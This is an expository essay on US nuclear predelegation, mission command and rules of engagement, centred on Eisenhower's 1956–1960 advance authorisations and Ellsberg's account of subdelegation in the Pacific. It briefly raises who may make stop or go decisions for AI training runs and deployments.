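# Predelegated nuclear authority, mission command and rules of engagement, and what they imply for decisions to stop or continue AI systems

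## Why armed forces delegate urgent decisions

In an armed force, a superior delegates by giving a subordinate the right to make a decision that would otherwise be the superior's. All armies delegate routine decisions. Delegation is more troublesome when a government would much rather keep a decision at the top but may need it made before an order can arrive, such as whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft or use a nuclear weapon. The United States has dealt with such decisions in three main ways. Predelegation is permission that a superior gives in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order. President Dwight Eisenhower gave several senior commanders such permission for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Under mission command, the superior states the aim and its limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, against whom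 and with what force a unit may act.

Armed forces delegate urgent decisions because the person with the authority may not have the time or information to decide for the person who has to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, because detecting the attack and sending the order also take time. In ordinary combat, according to the US Army manual ADP 6-0, reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them.

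Armed forces also delegate because commanders may be unable to contact their superiors. For centuries, naval captains sailed with written orders explaining what their governments expected of them while they were out of reach. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers treat nuclear predelegation as a descendant of that practice. In their account, planners revived it because a nuclear attack could come fast and by surprise, and because only a few people had the training to respond competently.

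How much better communications help depends on which of these problems a force faces. They help when the only problem is a slow line, but much less when the superior knows less than the subordinate. They don't help once an enemy has destroyed the line, and the subordinate can then follow the superior's wishes only by knowing them beforehand.

### Authority and ability

A chain of command is the series of people who pass an order from the person entitled to give it to the person who carries it out. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the American chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the head of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant command is a large headquarters with forces from several services and a continuing mission. During the Cold War, its head was called a commander in chief, or CINC. The chairman of the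 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, may relay orders but has no command authority. A combatant commander may assign command functions to subordinates but remains responsible to the president and the secretary for the mission.

Congress set this chain of command in law in 1986. Some observers had blamed the failed rescue mission in Iran in 1980 and the Marines' troubles in Beirut in 1983 on confusion over whether the services or the joint commands were in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) attributes the arrangement to an old tension between civilian control and uniformed leaders' freedom to operate.

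Authority is the legal right to give an order, while ability depends on physically having the weapon, the codes and the crew. People often have one without the other. Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that the crew of an American missile submarine in the Cold War could fire even after losing contact with the national leadership, and that bomber crews on airborne alert had the physical means to deliver their bombs for much of the early Cold War. Having the means did not by itself give these crews the right to use them. Conversely, a president who cannot reach the forces has the authority to order a strike but no way to carry it out, and an officer with a valid order may be unable to arm a weapon that has a coded lock.

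Predelegation is meant for cases in which nobody higher up answers, so it works only if the commander already has the authority and everything else needed to issue a legitimate launch order. Feaver and Geers conclude that the same commander could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. No technical barrier can prevent this, because one strong enough to stop a rogue commander would also stop a loyal one who had lost contact with the capital. The remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity, which the military spends heavily on securing, though Feaver and Geers still count a failure of integrity as a real risk.

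### Missed actions, mistaken actions and the always/never dilemma

A delegated decision can result in a missed action, which is a failure to act on a real threat, or a mistaken action, which is a response to a false one. Suppose an air defence officer has orders to fire on any aircraft that does not answer the radio. Few bombers will get past, but sooner or later the officer will shoot down an airliner with a broken radio. Stricter conditions for firing would save the airliner but let more bombers through. Unless the officer's information improves, changing the orders can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

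Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise, because either failure is close to intolerable. Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

The "always" half comes from deterrence. If an adversary believes that a massive or clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike first and early in a crisis. A high chance of failing to retaliate therefore does harm before anyone has attacked. This is why Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe, where a fault prevents an unwanted explosion, from one that fails "impotent", where a fault leaves the country unable to retaliate.

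The "never" half covers both accidental and unauthorised use. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) defines accidental use as the result of mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause. Unauthorised use occurs when the people who have custody of a weapon deliberately fire it without political approval, perhaps in defiance of their superiors or because enemy troops are about to overrun them. Sensors inside American warheads guard against accidents such as a dropped bomb by preventing detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude of its intended flight. Authentication procedures guard against a rogue officer by testing whether an order really comes from the top of the chain of command.

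Predelegation makes the "always" requirement easier to meet but the "never" requirement harder. An enemy can no longer hope to paralyse the force by killing one person, but more people can start a nuclear war on their own, whether by intent or, as Feaver told the senators, through confusion in the fog of battle. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement and call the problem a trilemma. This addition seems right, because even a general who fired exactly when a president would have wanted it would have taken over a decision that belongs to an elected official.

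Tighter control from above does not always work. Past reviews of the American system found that bureaucracies had invented ways around cumbersome procedures, and that their superiors did not properly understand the consequences of these workarounds. Feaver calls this the paradox of control. The more tightly leaders restrict subordinates, even to the point where they cannot do their jobs, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to get around the restrictions. He prefers reforms that give the president more time to decide, such as missile defences or sturdier links between the president and advisers. Time is one of the few things that can reduce both errors at once, because it improves the information behind the decision, but it helps only if the weapons remain usable while the president thinks.

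### Delegative and assertive control

Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* sorts nuclear command systems by how they settle this dilemma. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the means of carrying it out. This favours "never", because a force that loses contact with them does not fire. Delegative control favours "always", because commanders lower down have the weapons and some freedom to decide, so a force that loses contact could still fire.

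Narang used the terms "assertive" and "delegative" control in a book of his own, but came to think that they obscure the most important variable, which is when a state gives soldiers the ability to use its nuclear weapons. Every state that means to use its weapons must do this at some point. Arceneaux builds the timing into his definitions. Under delegative control, leaders hand over the ability in peacetime. Under assertive control, they hand it over late in a crisis, after serious fighting. Under conditional control, which falls between the two, leaders hold everything tightly in peacetime, but early in a crisis they assemble the weapons, remove the locks and pass the weapons to commanders.

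He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one; Narang thinks Pakistan, too, would hand over control early. These placements are informed guesses, since governments hide their procedures and outsiders infer most of them from strategy. The reasoning about conditional control is firmer. Arceneaux considers it, like delegative control, dangerous in a crisis, even though it looks like a prudent compromise. The other side may see the hurried assembly of weapons as preparation for an attack. Military and political aims may diverge just as the crisis begins, and the handover comes when everyone is least certain of what is going on. Narang adds that the soldiers who receive the weapons may have had little practice with them. Assertive control avoids most of these problems, but an enemy's first strike might disable the force.

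The United States doesn't fit well into either of the original categories. Narang judges that no other nuclear power hands over the ability to use its weapons to the same extent, but one person holds the legal authority to use US weapons.

### The three arrangements compared

Predelegation, mission command and rules of engagement each leave a different part of the decision to the subordinate. The table shows the American versions. Its entries on rules of engagement follow the standing rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue for all US forces. Only parts of those rules are public; the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, states that the full text is secret.

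| | Predelegated nuclear authority | Mission command | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the superior decides in advance | The conditions for use and the commanders who may act | The aim, the desired result and the limits | When, where, against whom and with what force a unit may act |
| What the subordinate judges | Whether the conditions hold and whether there is truly no time to reach the president | The method, and whether the orders still fit the situation | Whether an act or an intent is hostile, and what response the rules allow |
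| Who holds the authority | The president in law; named commanders in practice, once the conditions hold | The superior, with wide freedom for the subordinate inside the stated aim | The secretary of defense approves the standing rules; commanders at each level add their own within them |
| How it ends | The president revokes it, or resumes control when communications return | The unit completes the mission, or the superior issues new orders | A superior replaces the rules; the right and duty of unit self-defence remain |

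Nuclear predelegation gives a few people narrow permission to take actions with enormous consequences. Mission command gives broad permission to thousands of people, each of whom can do limited damage. Rules of engagement apply to just as many people but specify much more exactly what they may do. In principle, a president takes back predelegated authority as soon as reliable communication is restored. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis, when the commander may already have begun to act.

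### Who may order nuclear use today

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. According to Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Harry Truman introduced this practice at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces the rule's first written form to a paper the National Security Council adopted in 1948, which reserved the decision to the president. The rule rests largely on policy tradition, and lawyers support it by citing the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reaffirms the rule and adds that a human will stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

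If warned of an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, hear the options, and choose one, probably from a book of prepared plans. The president would then confirm their identity with personal codes, and the order would go to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service explains that the others on the call advise the president but don't have to agree, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The same procedure applies if the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, when no attack is under way and there is time to decide.

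That last case causes most of the current dispute. Truman adopted the rule of sole presidential authority to restrain generals, but its critics now want a check on the president. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict first use, and in one poll 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war with Iran had raised the risk of nuclear use by a president who, in their view, had many of the psychological traits that might lead to it.

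The president's sole authority does not rule out predelegation, because a commander who fires under advance instructions is legally carrying out an order the president has already given. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that it was not publicly known whether any such instructions were still in force.

Companies and governments that oversee AI systems may face a similar gap when a board or regulator would need days to decide and the system acts in minutes. Who may make a stop decision in that time, which pauses or shuts down a training run, a test or a deployed system? Should the same people be able to make a go decision, which starts, continues, restarts or releases one?

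## What Eisenhower's instructions allowed

Eisenhower faced a gap of this kind in air defence. Until the mid-1950s the armed forces needed the president's explicit permission to use any nuclear weapon, but a surprise raid by Soviet bombers might leave no time to ask for it. In August 1954 he appointed a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how technology could strengthen the country's forces and defences. The panel reported in February 1955. Its case for advance permission appears in *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes secret government records.

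Anti-aircraft weapons of the time often could not hit a fast, high-flying bomber. Supporters of nuclear warheads expected a bigger blast to make up for poor aim, and the panel wanted such warheads to become the main weapons of air defence. It also wanted crews to engage bombers as soon as warning systems identified them, while they were still far from their targets. The panel thought the minutes after detection would be too few and too hectic for a call to the White House, so it wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

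The panel thought this safe because the warheads were small and would explode high in the air. Even if crews fired every air defence weapon in the country, the total yield would be about that of one strategic bomb, and the panel dismissed the added radioactivity as inconsequential. On these assumptions, firing by mistake would do little harm on the ground compared with failing to fire, which could lead to the loss of a city. But the panel's reasoning covered only the direct effects of the explosions. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the archive presents, suggests that these weapons may have been among the most dangerous nuclear arms. They made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961, and advance permission could have led to their inadvertent use in a crisis.

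### From air defence to retaliation

The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, took up the panel's recommendations in August 1955 (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). In March 1956 the council's statement of basic policy, NSC 5602/1, provided for nuclear weapons in general war and in smaller operations "as authorized by the President". After a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Eisenhower approved an additional sentence that left the president to decide what authorisation to give in advance. This sentence made advance permission part of national policy but did not itself give any commander authority. *The President and the Bomb*, a document collection to which the historian Alex Wellerstein contributes, traces how it was added.

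Eisenhower signed the first such permission on 18 April 1956. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written two years later by the council's executive secretary, sets out its terms. Air defence forces could use nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, over the United States and its territories and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. The government still withholds a further item on the list.

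The White House meant to keep this secret. But in September 1957, *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, the head of Continental Air Defense Command, whether he would have to wire Washington before firing. He said no, but that he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". The Pentagon had cleared the interview. According to the National Security Archive, hardly anyone noticed it until *The New York Times* reported on it a year later, and the Pentagon then circulated clearer rules against discussing the subject.

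In May 1957 Eisenhower went much further. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft from that February, which would have allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons after a hostile attack almost anywhere if they could not get a decision from the president in time. The draft ruled out using them against minor attacks or to defend minor forces. It limited commanders to the number and size of weapons needed against necessary military targets, and required them to report to the president at once.

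A week before Eisenhower approved the final version, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept the most far-reaching part of the plan. It would give the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, advance authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president.

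The authorisation of 22 May 1957 added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It had no immediate effect because the Defense Department first had to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve them. This took another 20 months.

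Authority would have been useless to a commander without weapons. In March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) complained to Eisenhower that a practice alert had shown how slowly bombs might pass to the armed forces from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then held many of them. At a White House meeting in December 1958, Eisenhower said he felt that control over the weapons was slipping. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that dispersing them would lessen control, but warned that weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the dispersal plan, then turned to the draft instructions for using the weapons.

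### Eisenhower's editing

Eisenhower went over the drafts closely, and most of his known changes narrowed them. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the record of a meeting on 27 June 1958, where he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" but accepted that a fast response might require "greater delegation". Dulles was more worried about allies. He expected the instructions to leak, and thought that allied governments might then restrict nuclear use from their soil or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower's answer was to keep the instructions secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would certify that nobody else had seen them.

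The meeting produced one concession to Dulles. According to Lay, the revised draft made any nuclear defence of American troops abroad subject to agreements with the host country. Each commander would get a separate sealed document explaining which agreements applied.

On 10 September, Eisenhower spent about an hour and a half going over the next draft with Gordon Gray, his special assistant for national security. The draft gave a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port as an example of an attack. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this example. The navy had other ways to deal with a submarine it had found, and he compared the case to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, presumably because he did not regard an intrusion as an attack.

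Gray's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* records that Eisenhower would not accept the section on retaliation until it specified how a commander would authenticate a report of a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower talked at some length about the danger of nuclear strikes based on false reports, and recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama, which some listeners had taken for news of a real invasion. He also insisted on personally approving the commanders who would hold this authority.

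Eisenhower's smallest change was to add the word "clearly", so that commanders were to act only when the urgency of time and circumstances "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president. The Joint Chiefs kept the word in the orders they later prepared. Commanders could tell from it that Eisenhower wanted them to ask in doubtful cases, but they would still decide which cases were doubtful.

By December the drafters had limited what commanders could attack, and Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray told him that they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower then asked whether, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide to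 destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want to grow into a major war.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles replied that the document only set out principles and that each commander's own orders would deal with such contingencies. This only partly answered Eisenhower, who had just complained of an "infinite variety of conditions", because no set of orders could list them all. Eisenhower did not press the point but kept the paper for further study.

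The December discussion also limited subdelegation, in which someone who has been delegated authority passes it further down. The 1957 authorisation had let authority go as low as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. In September Eisenhower had added that he must specifically approve any commander at that level who would hold it. A fuller release of the December record, which the National Security Archive published in 1998, shows he was concerned that nobody should pass the authority to, for example, the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval.

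Eisenhower was still editing the instructions in November 1959. In a letter to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, he asked for wording that would avoid "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself. He also asked Gates to meet the commanders, so that all of them would be of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. He had evidently accepted by then that the text could not cover everything and that much would depend on whether the commanders understood it as he did.

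### The conditions for use

The main text has dates from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, writes that Eisenhower first approved it in January 1959 and that revisions continued until May 1960. Officials used this text to write separate orders for individual commanders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval of those orders to late 1959.

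The commanders in chief of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command are known to have held predelegated nuclear authority, and so did others. The Joint Chiefs called them "Authorizing Commanders". The secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if neither the president nor his successors could be reached, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

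An attack had to be large. The August 1958 draft defined it as an assault so big that it posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or its major forces. The final text described several such attacks:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States;
- missiles, bombers or other aircraft attacking a major American force;
- Soviet or Chinese forces making a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupied;
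- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The predelegated authority covered attacks on U.S. forces abroad or at sea only if the enemy showed "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". Sinking one gunboat would not meet this test, but a conventional offensive could, because the instructions drew no general line between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but Burr judges it consistent with Eisenhower's idea of deterrence.

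A commander also had to be unable to get a decision from the president in time. The order for Strategic Air Command assumed that after a nuclear attack the president would know about as much as the Defense Department did. Retaliation would therefore come on the president's order, unless immediate communication between them had become impossible. The commander had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs as well, and had to have authenticated the attack through procedures the president had approved. These terms appear in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which also required commanders to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

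Atlantic Command's version let its commander "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. The passage, from the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, seems hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand in 1958 that a commander know "in fact" that an attack had occurred. A nuclear strike on Washington would cut off communication with it, but several technical failures at once might do the same. The text around the passage remains classified and may contain further conditions.

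The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a lawful successor. Orders to aircraft could lapse with it, though no one could recall a ballistic missile in flight. The Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews carrying out retaliation that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

### Three cases in Bundy's summary

The clearest short account of the rules dates from September 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the instructions Johnson had approved that March. Those instructions were essentially the same as Eisenhower's. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) describes four emergencies. Air defence and sea defence of the United States followed the same rule, so they can be treated as one case, making three in all.

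| Purpose | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| To stop an air or space nuclear attack on the United States, or an imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| To retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
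| To answer a major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy noticed that commanders had the most freedom where they would do the least civilian damage. He traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. The Killian panel had made a similar argument nine years earlier.

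The principle has a weakness at sea. To stop an imminent missile attack, a commander must judge what a submarine is about to do, which is harder than recognising an attack that has already happened. Lay had seen a related problem in the August 1958 draft, which let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union, China or their allies. He asked whether it might instead come from a Middle Eastern country if fighting there drew in American forces. Sinking the wrong submarine with a nuclear depth charge might start a war even if it killed few people directly.

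Retaliation, a "strategic attack on the Soviet Union", would have been far more destructive. The United States adopted its first unified nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, in 1961. Burr cites a Joint Chiefs' estimate from that June that an attack by the plan's full force would kill some 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people. It is unclear how the advance instructions fitted with this plan.

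The ban on striking Soviet territory in the third case resulted from Eisenhower's own edits. One paragraph of the August 1958 draft allowed nuclear strikes on all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. Lay warned that, with long-range weapons, such defence might amount to retaliation. Eisenhower then told Gray that he did not want an attack on American forces abroad to authorise a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while the continental United States was uninvolved. By December, commanders could pursue an attacker into any territory they needed to, but could enter the Soviet Union only if the enemy had attacked the United States.

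The limit protected only the Soviet Union. Quarles confirmed to Eisenhower that it did not rule out attacks on China, and it did not rule out attacks on Eastern Europe either. Eisenhower thought that American forces could hit bases in China that threatened them, but should not go as far as attacking the city of Chungking with big weapons. Gray assured him that commanders would do only enough to remove the local threat.

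### A surprise attack in Germany

Suppose that in 1960 Soviet and East German divisions invade West Germany without warning. They use only conventional weapons, but they are overwhelming the American army there, and the commander in chief in Europe cannot reach Washington. Burr uses a similar case to show that conventional fighting alone could have given this commander authority to start a nuclear war.

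The commander in chief was one of the named holders of predelegated authority. The commander of the Seventh Army, who would be closer to the battle, was not authorized to act without specific presidential approval. The enemy belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* required. The invasion was also a major assault on major forces, evidently meant to destroy them. A border skirmish or an attack on a single convoy would not have met this condition.

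The order also made nuclear use subject to any agreement with the host government. Apparently no such agreement restricted the commander in West Germany. A State Department paper from the Berlin crisis of 1961, which Burr describes, found "no limitations" on American use of nuclear weapons there. Using aircraft from British bases, however, would have required the prime minister's agreement.

Next, the commander had to try to reach the president. One dead line would not justify acting alone if a radio link or another headquarters could relay the message. But under the rule as Bundy summarised it, the commander did not have to keep trying while the enemy destroyed the command. The duty therefore weakened as the battle got worse, so commanders under the most pressure would have the most freedom to act alone.

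If every effort failed, the commander could use nuclear weapons against the invading forces. Under the language Eisenhower heard in December 1958, this could include pursuing them into East Germany or Poland. Soviet territory remained off limits, even if the aircraft bombing the American army were flying from there.

This last restriction depended on whether the Soviet Union had also attacked the United States, which was hard to know when the line was dead. The readable part of the European order allowed retaliation only if a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred" and the commander had authenticated it by the prescribed procedures. If those procedures resembled Atlantic Command's, a complete loss of communications might have satisfied them. A loss caused by sabotage or conventional bombing during a war in Germany could then have been mistaken for a nuclear attack on the United States, making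 Soviet cities permitted targets.

Once communications were restored, the commander would need a new order for any further use. By then nuclear weapons might already have exploded in Central Europe, and the president would have to decide how to respond to Soviet retaliation. The "most significant imponderable", according to the National Security Archive, is whether Soviet leaders would have cooperated in keeping such a war limited. They publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, though perhaps partly to influence foreign opinion.

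### Passages still classified

The government released the full May 1957 authorisation in 1998. It released much of the main instructions in 2001 but withheld the rest. According to Burr, the Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to full release because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. Details of who was allowed to know about the instructions also remain secret.

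The individual orders have larger gaps. The published version of the European order is missing its subject line, its opening paragraphs and four whole pages. Officials withheld six pages of the Atlantic order and three of the Strategic Air Command order. Most of the missing text that can be identified by its heading concerns operational limitations and procedures, including what commanders could do once they had authenticated an attack. The National Security Archive adds that the file copies of all three orders are incomplete, and lines drawn across their pages suggest that later versions may have replaced them.

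These gaps matter most for judging how tightly Eisenhower constrained his commanders. The published text identifies some of them and the kinds of attack that could trigger their authority, but a withheld page might contain a strict limit on the number of weapons, or an exception that undid one of his edits.

### Why civilians accepted less control

The main argument for the policy was deterrence, since Soviet leaders who believed such instructions existed could not expect to prevent retaliation by striking Washington. The instructions also suited American strategy in Europe, where military planners expected to use nuclear weapons early in any major war. In a December memorandum, the White House (1954) recorded Eisenhower's position that if American forces were to stay in Europe, "we must and will retain the freedom" to use nuclear weapons first. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate the risks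 of predelegation because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

Secrecy weakens this argument, because instructions cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about them. Partridge had made the air defence permission public, but Eisenhower kept the rest secret. In January 1960 his advisers discussed how to keep a congressional committee from asking about advance authority. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower suggested telling the committee only that for "extremely critical situations" he had taken the measures he thought necessary to let major forces defend themselves. Burr knows of no published reference to the instructions before the early 1980s.

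Soviet planners may have guessed that such instructions existed, and the possibility alone might have deterred them. But the secrecy makes more sense if Eisenhower also wanted the instructions in case deterrence failed. They would then let commanders save their forces or retaliate, while the limits on targets might keep a war in Europe from becoming a war between the two homelands. The National Security Archive similarly argues that presidents issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out exchange. The early war plans conflicted with that purpose because they called for a massive first blow. In 1968 Johnson's advisers persuaded him to replace the instructions, which they considered dangerous.

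The political scientist Peter Roman asked in "Ike's Hair Trigger" (1998) why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted greater danger. Part of the answer may be that the civilians were more worried about other things. In June 1958 the State Department raised the political advantage of keeping control with the president, but Lay noted that Dulles did not press the point. Dulles focused instead on relations with allies.

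Eisenhower probably did not think he was giving up much control. He chose the commanders, trusted them not to exceed their orders, and went through drafts clause by clause. This gave him a great deal of influence beforehand, but he would have almost none if a commander cut off from Washington had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and, in doing so, what "major" and "clearly" meant. The meeting he asked Gates to hold was his best chance to find out whether the commanders read those words as he did.

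## How the authority spread and was narrowed, 1957 to 1968

Daniel Ellsberg's account is the main evidence that nuclear authority spread far below the six or seven commanders who were supposed to read Eisenhower's instructions. Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force. In the autumn of 1959, while Eisenhower was asking for his commanders to be of "one mind", Ellsberg was travelling around the Pacific to learn what officers there thought they could do with their nuclear weapons.

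### Subdelegation in the Pacific

Ellsberg belonged to a task force studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in chief of Pacific Command. Felt let its members "talk to anyone, see anything". According to Ellsberg's *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), they visited every command post in the region in 1959 and 1960, including those in Hawaii, Guam, Tokyo and Taiwan and on the command ship of the Seventh Fleet.

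Ellsberg learned that Eisenhower had authorised commanders like Felt to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if the president was incapacitated or they lost contact with Washington. Felt had given his subordinates the same authority under similar conditions. Ellsberg also learned that Hawaii's links to Washington and to the western Pacific each failed about once a day.

In an interview that the website Naked Capitalism (2017) republished, Ellsberg added that Felt's subordinates had delegated the authority again, until majors and colonels could decide that their commanders were gone and it was time to attack. One of these officers was a major at Kunsan in South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 planes with targets in Russia and China. Each plane had a 1.1-megaton bomb, and Ellsberg estimated that any two of these bombs equalled all the bombs of the Second World War. He told a news conference in 1977 that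 the major "felt he could order these planes into action", according to the newspaper report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*.

At Kadena air base on Okinawa, planes like these stood ready to take off on ten minutes' notice. The officer in charge let Ellsberg's group choose when to hold that day's practice alert. Pilots raced in by jeep from all over the base, climbed into ten bombers and started the engines.

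The released documents support the first part of Ellsberg's account by showing that Eisenhower gave such authority to several commanders. Papers from 1968 list Pacific Command among the recipients of a later version. But the individual orders released in 1998 were for the European, Atlantic and strategic commands, so they don't show the terms given to Felt. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had seen an authorisation for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting, but no such document is among those orders. He also dates the delegation to 1958, when Eisenhower was still editing drafts.

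The claim about subdelegation rests on Ellsberg's testimony. Felt may have been within the rules when he delegated to the Seventh Fleet, since the 1957 authorisation allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered fleets. Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine Summary* that Eisenhower allowed his theatre commanders to delegate further. By the end of 1958, though, Eisenhower was insisting on approving each such officer himself, and the released papers do not show whether he approved any such officer under Felt.

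The major, who had a dozen planes, ranked far below any officer the known documents authorize. Either Eisenhower's limit had broken down in the Pacific or the major was wrong about his authority, and Ellsberg's evidence fits both explanations. In a crisis, an officer with armed planes and no communications who believed he was entitled to launch could have started a nuclear war, whether or not he had the authority.

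Ellsberg lost the nuclear documents he had copied, and he wrote much of his later work from notes he made in the 1970s. But the 1998 releases confirmed what he had said about Eisenhower at the 1977 news conference, several years before the earliest published reference that Burr knows of. That is a reason to take the claim about Felt seriously, but it does not prove it.

If Ellsberg was right about the daily failures, they undercut one of Eisenhower's safeguards. For forces overseas, a commander could act only after a major attack, and only if he could not reach the president in time. Where the line failed every day and there was no other route to Washington, losing contact was almost no evidence that a war had begun. Nearly all the protection then came from the requirement that there be an attack. But a false report of an attack might arrive during an outage in a real crisis, such as the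 1958 confrontation over Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast. Subdelegation increased the number of officers who could mistakenly act on such a report. If each independently had the same small chance of doing so, ten officers would be about ten times as likely as one to start a war by accident.

Better communications would have reduced the danger, and according to Ellsberg the Pacific eventually got them, "but the delegations never changed".

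### General Partridge and the limits of secrecy

Eisenhower's officials were inconsistent about secrecy. They wanted the public to know about nuclear air defence weapons, and the White House wanted to keep secret only the permission to fire them. In December 1956 Herbert Loper, a Pentagon official, argued for an announcement because the armed forces would be putting the weapons near where people lived.

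General Partridge revealed that secret in his magazine interview of September 1957. His full answer made the permission sound broader than it was. He said the president had approved using "any weapon at our disposal if there is a hostile aircraft in the system", but did not mention Eisenhower's conditions.

According to the National Security Archive's account, Partridge's command kept using the published interview to brief journalists. About a year later the Pentagon sent a broadly worded message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge was unsure whether it applied to his command, so he disregarded it. On 7 October 1958 Jack Raymond reported in *The New York Times* that the air defence command could fire a nuclear weapon in combat without Eisenhower's specific approval. Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, demanded an explanation, then told Eisenhower that Partridge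 was contrite and that his confusion was understandable.

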